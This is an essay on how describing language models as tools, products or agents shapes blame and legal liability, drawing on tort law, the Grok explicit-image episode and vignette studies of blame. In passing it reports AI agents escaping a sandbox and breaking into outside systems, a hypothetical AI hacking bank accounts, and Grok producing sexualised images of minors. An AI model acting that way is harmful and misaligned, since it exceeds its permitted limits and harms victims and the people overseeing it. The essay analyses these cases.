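# Tool, product or agent? How framing a language model shapes blame for its outputs

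## What do the three framings say, and who could be blamed?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A company trains it on a very large body of writing, and people then give it questions or tasks in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do newer systems that can search the web, send messages or make purchases. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost half of American adults had reported using such chatbots by June 2026.

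Language models sometimes produce false or harmful outputs. Lawyers, companies and the public disagree about who should answer for the harm, partly because they have different ideas of what a language model is. A framing here is a description of the model that suggests who is responsible for what it does. Three framings are common: tool, product and agent.

### An invented case

Suppose a travel firm with a dozen employees puts a chatbot on its website. The firm pays a large AI company for access to the underlying language model, and has added a page of standing instructions, a chat window and its own logo. A customer who wants to book a trip with a change of planes in a third country types a question about whether she needs a visa for the stopover. The chatbot's answer is no, which is wrong. The airline refuses to let her board, and she loses $2,400 in fares and hotel bookings.

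| Party | In the travel case | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trains the underlying model) | The AI company | The training, the tests before release, the warnings and terms for firms that buy access |
| Deployer (offers users a service built on a model) | The travel firm | The standing instructions, the interface, and whether the chatbot takes visa questions at all |
| User (gives the model its instructions in a particular case) | The customer | The wording of the question, and what she leaves out, such as her nationality |
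| Victim (suffers the harm) | The customer again | Whether she relies on the answer or checks it with an embassy |

One party can fill two of these roles. Here the customer is both user and victim, but if a colleague had typed the question for her, the colleague would be the user. OpenAI is both developer and deployer when someone uses ChatGPT directly. When the developer and deployer are separate companies, as with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was built on an OpenAI model, Nguyen and colleagues expect them to agree by contract how to share the risk. That seems optimistic for a travel firm with twelve employees, which will probably accept the AI company's standard terms.

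The list of who could be blamed can also grow. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the software that coordinates a task from the model provider and any outside services, and holds each answerable for what it promises. If the travel chatbot had looked up the visa rule in someone else's faulty database, the database's owner would join the list.

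### Tool, product, agent

Under the tool framing, the model is an instrument, and whoever uses it is responsible for the result. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports interviews with designers and software developers. When they found a use of language models acceptable, they most often described the model as a tool and kept the final decision, and the responsibility for it, with a human. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." In the travel case, the customer could be blamed under this framing for asking the question and acting on the answer without checking it. The travel firm could equally be blamed, because it uses the model to do what a clerk once did.

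Under the product framing, the model is a manufactured good, like a car, and its maker is responsible for defects in the design or the warnings. The customer would blame the AI company for selling a model that confidently misstates visa rules, or for failing to warn people that it does. A separate legal test determines what counts as a defect.

Under the agent framing, the model acts either for itself or for somebody else. If it acts for itself, the chatbot is to blame, as when a customer complains that it misled her. If it acts for somebody else, as a clerk does, blame passes to that party, whom lawyers call the principal. It is not obvious who a model's principal would be in law. Most people would probably name the travel firm, but *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's long statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies the word "principals" to Anthropic,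 the businesses that build on its models and the end users.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) says that public and legal debate tends to offer only two of these answers. Either the AI is a mere tool and the person who gave the instruction is fully responsible, or it is a product and the company that built it is fully responsible. These answers can overlap. A hammer is both a tool and a product, and a carpenter's responsibility for where she swings it does not release the manufacturer if the head flies off. Yao accepts that, even where a person controls an AI system step by step, the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings still apply.

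### Cause, blame and payment

People often misunderstand each other here because "responsible" has several meanings. Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to show this. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone aboard. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but a court held him responsible anyway. A storm can help cause a wreck, but nobody can blame it or hold it liable for damages.

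In the travel case, many things kept the customer from flying. She would have flown if the AI company had trained its model differently, if the travel firm had blocked visa questions, or if she had called the embassy. The chatbot's output was also a cause, whether or not chatbots can be blamed.

Moral blame requires more than helping to cause harm. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, describes a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase. If he stumbled because a child ran into him, he helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame, because he had no control over it. He is also not to blame if someone had just put the vase behind a door and he could not have known it was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds the freedom to act otherwise as another common condition, alongside control and knowledge.

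On these conditions, much depends on what the travel firm knew. It controlled whether the chatbot answered visa questions. If an employee had tried ten such questions before launch and seen three wrong answers, the moral case against the firm would be strong. The AI company knew that its model sometimes invents facts, though it knew nothing about this customer. The customer knew that she was typing to a machine, but she may have had little reason to doubt a travel firm's answer about travel.

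Blame can also be shared among so many people that it is hard to assign to any one of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and an inadequate response to accident reports all contributed, and the two researchers who studied the accidents found it hard to blame a single person. Some European rules on AI avoid this difficulty by giving duties to each party involved, from provider to deployer to human overseer. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that these rules do so without addressing whether the model or the person acted.

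Who must pay is a separate question from who is to blame. A company can owe compensation for a defective product even if, as in Johnson's example, it did everything possible to make the product safe. Conversely, people may blame a chatbot that cannot pay anyone. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under current tort law an AI system is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it, a jury cannot assign it legal fault, and any compensation has to come from a human or a company. Ordinary people also seem to distinguish blame from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and others in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected the developers to pay more.

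This separation somewhat weakens a well-known worry. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a growing "responsibility gap": the less people can control what a computer does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. That is plausible as an argument about blame, but it doesn't follow that the victim must bear the loss, because the law has long made some people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault.

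### Three kinds of liability

Tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful injury, has more than one basis for deciding who pays. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the example of a driver who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that there was an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury directly enough for the defendant to have anticipated such a result.

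The travel customer could argue that the firm was careless to release an untested chatbot to the public. But she lost only money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss than for physical injury or damaged property. She might do better with a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements. Yao lists it among the doctrines that suit cases where people and AI systems plan together.

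Under strict product liability, the maker or seller of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even without proof of carelessness. If a new toaster has faulty wiring and sets fire to a kitchen, the manufacturer is liable even if it inspected every unit carefully. A common justification is that a business can bear or insure against such a loss more easily than the person harmed. The travel customer could use this rule against the AI company only if a court accepted that the model is a product, and she would still face the problem that her loss is only money. Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. The line between a product and a service also remains unsettled in the United States, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic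 AI* (2026), and an AI agent falls on both sides of it.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that another person commits while acting on one's behalf. *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine* (Geistfeld, 2024) describes its most common form, in which an employer or principal is liable for wrongs that an employee or agent commits within the scope of the job. If a delivery driver carelessly crashes the company van on a delivery, the company pays. It ordinarily would not pay if the driver had borrowed the van for a private trip. By analogy, the travel firm would pay for its chatbot's bad advice as it would for a clerk's. The analogy is flawed, however, because the employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and a chatbot cannot commit a legal wrong. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes AI systems in tort law as objects,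 incapable of legal responsibility however autonomous they become.

As a first guide, the tool framing corresponds to the user's negligence, the product framing to strict liability, and the agent framing to vicarious liability. But a developer can also be negligent, and so can an employer who never checks a clerk's work.

### Why a language model fits none of them neatly

Nobody at the AI company wrote the sentence about the visa. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that people do not program Anthropic's models directly. During training, the models learn their own strategies, which their developers mostly do not understand.

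The same researchers traced how one kind of false answer arises in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but an internal signal for a familiar name switches that default off. The signal sometimes fires when the name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. By manipulating these signals, the researchers could make the model state quite consistently that an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays chess. A similar mechanism may lie behind a wrong answer about a familiar airport, but the experiment concerned people's names, and the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

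The customer did not determine the sentence either. Her wording influenced it, and she might have got a better answer by mentioning her passport, but she wanted a true answer. Users determine even less when the system can take actions. In Yao's example, a user tells the software to book the cheapest flight to a conference, and it may then compare airlines, enter the payment details and buy the ticket with no further human input.

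Each framing fits a language model imperfectly. A tool such as a hammer does not supply content that its owner never asked for, as a model can. A defective product, such as a toaster with bad wiring, departs from its maker's plan, but a model's made-up answers come from the same process as its correct ones, so it is hard to say that anything broke. Unlike a model, a human agent such as a clerk can lose her job or pay damages for bad advice. She can also usually explain what she was thinking, but a model's explanation can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not the method they had found inside the model.

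*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives an older account of why two such different descriptions of one machine can both seem right. It considers how a human player might predict a chess computer's moves. The player could work from the physical state of the circuits, which is hopeless in practice. She could take what Dennett called the design stance, working from the program and assuming that it runs as its designers meant it to. Or she could take the intentional stance, crediting the machine with a goal (checkmate) and information (the position on the board) and asking which move would be most rational. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the one that worked.

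Both stances apply to the travel chatbot. In terms of its design, it is a program that produces likely text, and nobody connected it to an official list of visa rules. In terms of its apparent goals, it was trying to help and believed that no visa was necessary. Both descriptions help predict what the chatbot will do next, but the first draws attention to the people who trained the model and set up the service, while the second makes the chatbot itself seem to blame.

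Dennett's argument does not support that last step. He treated the choice of stance as a practical matter. People can switch stances at will, and taking the intentional stance does not commit them to believing that the machine really has beliefs or is a moral agent. A person can therefore find it useful to say that a chatbot wants to please its users and still hold that blaming it makes no sense. Developers themselves mix the vocabularies. Askell and Carlsmith, for example, describe Claude as Anthropic's "production model" and also hope that it will be a good and wise "agent".

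People who sue also combine the framings. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman over a mass shooting at Florida State University, on behalf of the estate of one of the people killed. The alleged gunman had used ChatGPT. In Rinkerman's account, the complaint treats ChatGPT as a product with a defective design, as an object that OpenAI negligently entrusted to someone unfit to have it, and as a participant in discussions that amounted to "co-conspiring" with him. The claim for battery, the deliberate infliction of physical harm, is against the alleged gunman alone.

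## Who describes models as tools, products or agents in public, and why?

A legal complaint like Joshi's can use several framings at once, because a plaintiff needs only one to succeed. In public debate, people usually pick one framing and defend it against the others.

### Four descriptions and their defenders

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is a prominent defender of the agent framing. He said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because no earlier technology could make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He repeated the claim at Davos in January 2026. *When AI decides* (The News International, 2026) quotes the example he gave there. Harari said that a person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, while AI is a knife that makes this decision itself.

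If the knife decides, the person holding it has at least a partial excuse. But this does not settle who should compensate the victim, who could still blame whoever made such a knife or whoever left it on the kitchen table.

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already replied to the *Daily Show* interview in a signed post on the institute's website, *AI is not an agent* (2025). Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. Margaryan also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaborators need a similar capacity for moral responsibility.

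Margaryan wants a human "at the helm" but does not say whether this is the user or the designer. The post cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs for the view that agency that seems to pass to machines actually passes to the people who design and control them. So someone can call AI a tool without putting all the blame on users.

Harari and Margaryan also mean different things by "agent". Harari uses the word for any system that chooses among options by itself, while Margaryan requires intention and self-reflection. A model could easily be an agent in Harari's sense and not in Margaryan's. Harari's sense is relevant to whether the user was in control, and Margaryan's is closer to what a model would need to deserve blame itself.

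The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, prefers the word "product". In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, EPIC staff members Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that a language model has no awareness of any message in the words it predicts. They describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong after her son's conversations with it became delusional. ChatGPT produced a long confession, which they regard as text that only resembled an error analysis, with no insight into what had happened. Anthropic's arithmetic experiment, in which Claude described a method it had not used, somewhat supports this view.

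Williams and Tobin-Miyaji object to human-like language largely because of how it affects blame. If a headline says that a chatbot lied, readers think about the chatbot and forget the company that built it. They would rather people wrote that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" than that it changed its mind. EPIC has also published a model bill that would make developers liable for the harm their chatbots cause. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call chatbots "tools" throughout, yet still hold the developer responsible.

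Part of their case is now out of date. In January 2026 they dismissed as marketing the idea that AI could act as an agent in any meaningful way, but by July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their argument for making developers liable still holds, and it may even be stronger if the product can do more damage.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans use a fourth description, calling language models cultural and social technologies. In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell explains that a model learns from what people have written and has no direct contact with the world they wrote about. It summarises and recombines their knowledge, so he groups it with writing, print and libraries. Farrell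 and Shalizi also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which simplify more information than any one person could handle and lose some of it.

The comparison suggests a different way to think about blame, though this goes beyond Farrell's own argument. If a library book contains a dangerous medical error, a reader might blame the author, the publisher, or a librarian who recommended it. A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no single author, because the model has blended many texts, so the people left to blame are those who chose the texts and those who offered the result as advice. The comparison with bureaucracies is less encouraging for victims, because it can be very hard to find the person at fault when a large office loses somebody's file.

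Gopnik and her colleagues also doubt that models can innovate much without contact with the world. That claim has held up less well than their comparison of models to libraries, which does not depend on it.

### Grok and the pen

A company that first had to sell a system and then had to explain its failures provides one test of whether people choose the framing that suits them. Elon Musk's company xAI developed the chatbot Grok, which Musk's social network X offers to users. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

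An X user called DogeDesigner defended Grok by writing that blaming it for inappropriate images was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", since the person holding the pen decides what it writes. Soap Central's *We're not kidding* has the full post. Musk replied to the comparison on 3 January 2026, as VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content* reported, and warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account then repeated the warning. Ars Technica headlined its story *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material).

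The warning is reasonable, because a person who asks for a sexual image of a child deserves blame, whatever Grok is. The comparison with a pen is much weaker, because a pen adds nothing to what its holder writes. When someone typed "put her in a bikini", Grok generated the body underneath. In August 2025, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge selected Grok's "Spicy" setting with an innocuous prompt and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity, as Parker Molloy recounts in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Even DogeDesigner hedged, writing that "What you get depends a lot on what you put in", whereas what a pen writes depends entirely on its holder.

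Musk's explanation soon changed. By 14 January, according to Lawfare, he was blaming "adversarial hacking" and promising to fix bugs. His longer statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*, mixes all three framings. He said that Grok makes images only when users request them, which treats it as a tool, like the earlier comparison to a pen. He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests because its operating principle is to obey the law. That is closer to describing an agent, since a pen cannot refuse anything. He added that if hacking makes Grok do something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately", which is how a manufacturer might talk about a product. All three framings put little blame on the decisions that xAI and X had made.

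xAI's marketing had been quite different. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the company had developed "spicy mode" to generate explicit content and had used it as a marketing point, Engadget reported in *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*. If that is right, xAI advertised Grok's permissiveness as a feature, and its owner later held users responsible for what the feature produced.

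### The chatbot's apology

While X blamed its users, several news organisations quoted Grok. On 28 December 2025, Grok had posted an image of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing. A user later asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note", according to Futurism's *Buck Stopper*. The resulting text expressed deep regret and said that safeguards had failed and xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that nobody at xAI had posted it.

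Molloy collected coverage that attributed statements and actions to Grok. A Reuters headline began "Grok says", CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, and Newsweek reported in its headline that Grok had apologised. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'*, but Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

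Molloy argues that such headlines put the blame on the chatbot while Musk and his executives avoid scrutiny. A second Ars Technica article, *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, makes the same complaint. The technology journalist Casey Newton, however, told User Mag that he had some sympathy for reporters who had asked the company for comment, been turned down, and had only Grok's reply to print.

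The critics are right that the apology was not a company statement, since a different prompt would presumably have produced a defiant note. But the headlines may not have protected xAI. A user's prompt and newsrooms supplied the human-like language, while Musk mostly relied on the tool framing. The apology did not seem to distract politicians either. Senator Ron Wyden said in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) that companies should be "fully responsible" for the harmful results of what their chatbots generate. Fortune (2026) reported that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told X to deal with the problem urgently.

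The reporters may not have had any motive for writing this way. Farrell discusses the anthropologist Scott Atran's idea that people have a mental mechanism for detecting agents, which is triggered too easily, so they see faces in clouds and intentions in computers. He also cites Dan Sperber, who thinks people expect from birth that speech will be relevant. Until recently, almost anything that produced fluent sentences had a mind.

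*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly 15 years of research papers, and news about them, portrayed technology as human-like. The method hides the name of a technology in a sentence and has a language model guess the missing word. If "he" or "she" is a likelier guess than "it", the sentence counts as treating the technology as human-like. Scores in the papers rose steadily over time, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited. This supports the complaint about headlines, but it also suggests that journalists picked up some of the habit from researchers. The study did not cover advertising, so it provides little evidence about whether companies describe technology this way to sell it.

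### Whom the regulators pursued

Regulators pursued the companies, but they did not all choose the same one. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against the company that provides X. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) lists the duties at issue. The case leaves out xAI because of the law's scope, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law*. Bonta instead pursued the developer, demanding on 16 January that xAI stop the creation and distribution of the images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Ten days later the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

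The British and European cases can go ahead without anyone deciding whether Grok is a tool or an agent. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to manage the risk that people will use it to commit certain offences. That duty would apply even if the pen comparison were perfect, because it concerns how people are likely to use the platform.

The cases therefore depend on what the company did beforehand. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. These facts look bad for the companies whether Grok is described as a tool, a product or an agent.

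The regulators have not yet established that anyone broke the law. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, and it had made no findings. It can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In early December Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as a test to come. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters had found Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

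### Did the agents go "rogue"?

By the summer of 2026, people were arguing about systems that take actions. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Many people said the agents had gone rogue. Mike Masnick disagreed on his technology blog Techdirt in August, arguing that the agents had done what their developers asked, which was to "accomplish some goal by any means necessary".

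Calling a model a tool, a product or an agent affects who seems to be at fault for its outputs. An employer gets some sympathy when an employee acts without authorization, but not when the employee was carrying out the employer's reckless order.

Masnick's argument works well for Anthropic's tests. Some of the prompts described everything around the models as a simulation, but a configuration error made this untrue. A model that found a way out could reasonably treat it as part of the exercise, so whoever set up the test seems to be at fault.

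The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Its agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. The use of a sandbox suggests that OpenAI did not intend to let them pursue their task by any means. They could also have gone rogue while pursuing an assigned goal, just as a rogue trader is often trying to make money for the bank by means the bank has forbidden. OpenAI would still bear some blame if it should have expected the sandbox to fail.

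Masnick also mixes his vocabulary. He puts the responsibility on people, but in the same piece he takes Dennett's intentional stance towards Anthropic's models, writing that they "reasonably concluded" that the way out was part of the simulation.

### How developers describe their own models

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

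Microsoft seems to want a system that people can always stop using, like a tool. But it also gives the system a code of conduct, which a tool wouldn't need. The code's rule against working around the rules only makes sense for a system that might find a way to do it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses the language of agency much more openly. Askell and Carlsmith explain that they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because it learned from human writing, and that they think some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. They compare Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment instead of a checklist. They fear that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this is not in the person's interest, might generalise and make Claude care more about covering itself than about the person it is helping.

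Anthropic uses the constitution partly to train Claude, and hopes that Claude will come to fit the description. The constitution is therefore a poor guide to what Claude already is, which Anthropic does not claim to know. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the company's explanation that it uses the word "it" for Claude in a special sense, to refer to a new kind of entity.

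A critique in the Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* distinguishes whether Claude can approximate human judgment in narrow cases from whether anyone should describe it as exercising judgment at all. The second question matters for blame because a company that credits its model with judgment might later say that a harmful decision was the model's own.

Anthropic's text would make that defence difficult. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, reads it as ranking Claude's principals, with Anthropic first and users last, and giving Anthropic's decision-making processes final authority. A company that claims final authority over its agent looks a lot like a principal in the legal sense too. Askell and Carlsmith also concede that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. A victim's lawyer could quote this as evidence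 that the company knew of the risk.

### Opportunism, or different uses?

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji accuse developers of advertising models as autonomous to raise revenue, and of describing them in human-like terms to distance themselves from harm. The Grok case supports only part of this. Musk's explanations were convenient for his companies, but in the main one he described Grok as something that users control, so framing a model as a tool can also shield a company from blame.

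Critics also have interests, though a description that serves someone's interests can still be true. EPIC is promoting a bill, and Farrell tells readers to take into account that he is close to one of the views he describes.

The best reply to the charge of opportunism is that one system can be a tool in one use and act like an agent in another. Suppose the travel customer pastes a hotel's cancellation policy into the chatbot and asks for a translation. She has chosen the task and supplied the text, so the chatbot is working much like a dictionary. If she tells it to rebook her whole trip, it may choose the airline, route and fare. The travel firm could honestly call it a tool in the first case and an agent in the second. Grok's uses differed too, since a user who uploaded a photograph and asked for a bikini had chosen more of the result than Weatherbed had by selecting "Spicy".

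This defence works only if the description changes because the use has changed. In under two weeks, Musk's explanation for the same wave of images went from users to hackers and bugs. The AI company Perplexity is a harder case. It offers what Masnick calls an "agentic browser", which can shop on a user's behalf. When Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site, the company emphasised that a user drives the browser. That was convenient, but the two descriptions are compatible, since an assistant can choose which toilet paper to buy and still be acting for someone else.

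## Does describing a model as an agent change whom people blame?

Companies and their critics tend to assume that how a model is described affects whom people blame when it does harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Psychologists test ideas like this by asking participants to read vignettes, short invented stories about some harm, and rate how much each party is to blame.

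An experimenter can make a model seem more like an agent by changing what it does. In one version of a story, the travel customer picks a flight and the chatbot books it, while in another she asks for a cheap trip and the chatbot picks the flight. The experimenter can also keep the events the same and change only the words, from "the customer used the chatbot to book the wrong flight" to "the chatbot booked the wrong flight".

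To test the effect of framing, a study has to change how the model is described while keeping what it does the same. If people blame a customer less when a chatbot picked her flight, that may be because she did less.

### Who chose to hack the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. The studies mostly varied what the system did. In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, which Brown never suggested. Participants rated the AI and Brown on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. The 50 people in Study 1 gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Brown 45.

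Study 2, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When Brown chose both the goal and the means, telling the AI to get money by hacking the bank, participants rated his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When he asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the bank, his rating fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7.

In the remaining version, the AI also chose the goal. Brown mentioned only that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence. Participants gave the AI 73.2 and Brown 49.4, almost exactly the same as when the AI chose only the means, even though this version sounds much more alarming.

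Carro and Lagnado think that participants mostly blamed whoever did the harmful act knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint. The AI already met that description when it chose to hack the bank, so also choosing the goal added little blame. They connect this to the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that blame depends on control. In this theory, people ask whether someone freely chose the behaviour, whether that behaviour physically caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or expected the result. Brown did not want or expect a hack in either story. People may also not care much who first wanted the money, because wanting money is innocent in itself.

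The participants' judgments about cause support this explanation. Carro and Lagnado asked them how likely the loss would have been without each party. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI, yet they blamed him far more. So their blame did not depend only on whether a party had made a difference to the outcome.

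However, just over 50 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference. Brown's rating of 49.4 is also strange, because he had asked the AI for nothing. Individual ratings varied widely, and some people may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

The stories differ in wording as well as events. The one in which Brown orders the hacking calls him "a malicious user", while the one in which the AI chooses the means describes it as taking "the initiative" and deciding "autonomously". Most of the shift in blame probably comes from the events, since ordering a bank hack is clearly worse than asking for money, but the study cannot show how much the wording contributed.

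### The same act by a person and a machine

In Study 3, with 160 new participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. The table combines the blame ratings with those from Study 2.

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
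| Chose to hack after a request for money | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The human received more blame than the AI for every act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because people see AI as less autonomous. A person ordered to rob a bank can refuse, so obeying suggests that he shares the criminal aim. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for workplaces, where people may hold a human more responsible because the AI she works with seems to have less freedom to choose.

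The table also helps explain why some results appear to conflict. When an AI chooses to hack, people blame it more than the user who started it, but less than they would blame a person who made the same choice. Someone who read only Study 1 might conclude that people are harsh on machines, and someone who read only Study 3 that they are lenient.

An experiment from before ChatGPT also compared the same act by different parties. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions. The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anybody fell ill. Each participant read one version and rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

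What Jarvis knew affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than either. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer call this the "inverse outcome effect", since people usually blame humans more for worse outcomes.

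The researchers suspect that when harm is real, people look for a human to hold responsible rather than blame the robot. If so, calling a model an agent might protect a company least when somebody has been hurt. But participants could rate only the robot, Jarvis, so the study does not show whether they blamed anyone else. The drop in Jarvis's blame was barely statistically significant when it knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

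Other studies have had mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite experiments in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans, and one on healthcare in which people blamed both about equally. In another experiment, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Whether people blame machines more than humans probably depends on the act and on what people expect of each.

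### What happens when the story includes a developer?

Study 4 added the AI's developer to the story about Brown, which had not included a company before. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests, which experts said could have revealed the problem. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2, the AI's at 68.5 and Brown's at 36.4. Without the developer in the story, Brown's rating had been 49.7 and the AI's 73.7, but the drop in the AI's rating was not statistically significant.

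Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only people's judgments of other humans, which goes a little beyond their data. The AI's rating fell by about five points and Brown's by about thirteen, but the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. They were also comparing people recruited for separate studies, and Brown's fall only just reached significance.

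Still, Brown's blame fell even though he behaved worse in the new story. He left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer said that it expected users to watch the system closely. If his negligence had any effect on his blame, it should have raised it.

The developer's presence did not reduce the blame Brown received when he ordered the hacking. In that version, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer a blame rating of 77.8 and Brown 87.5. If people judge Grok's case the same way, they could blame xAI heavily without excusing the users who asked for illegal images.

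Carro and Lagnado present their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, since participants blamed humans even when an AI had chosen the means. This shows that people will find someone to blame, but not that they are right to, which was the question Matthias raised. Blame was also easy to assign because the developer in the story was obviously at fault. A harder case would involve a developer that had run every reasonable test and found no problems.

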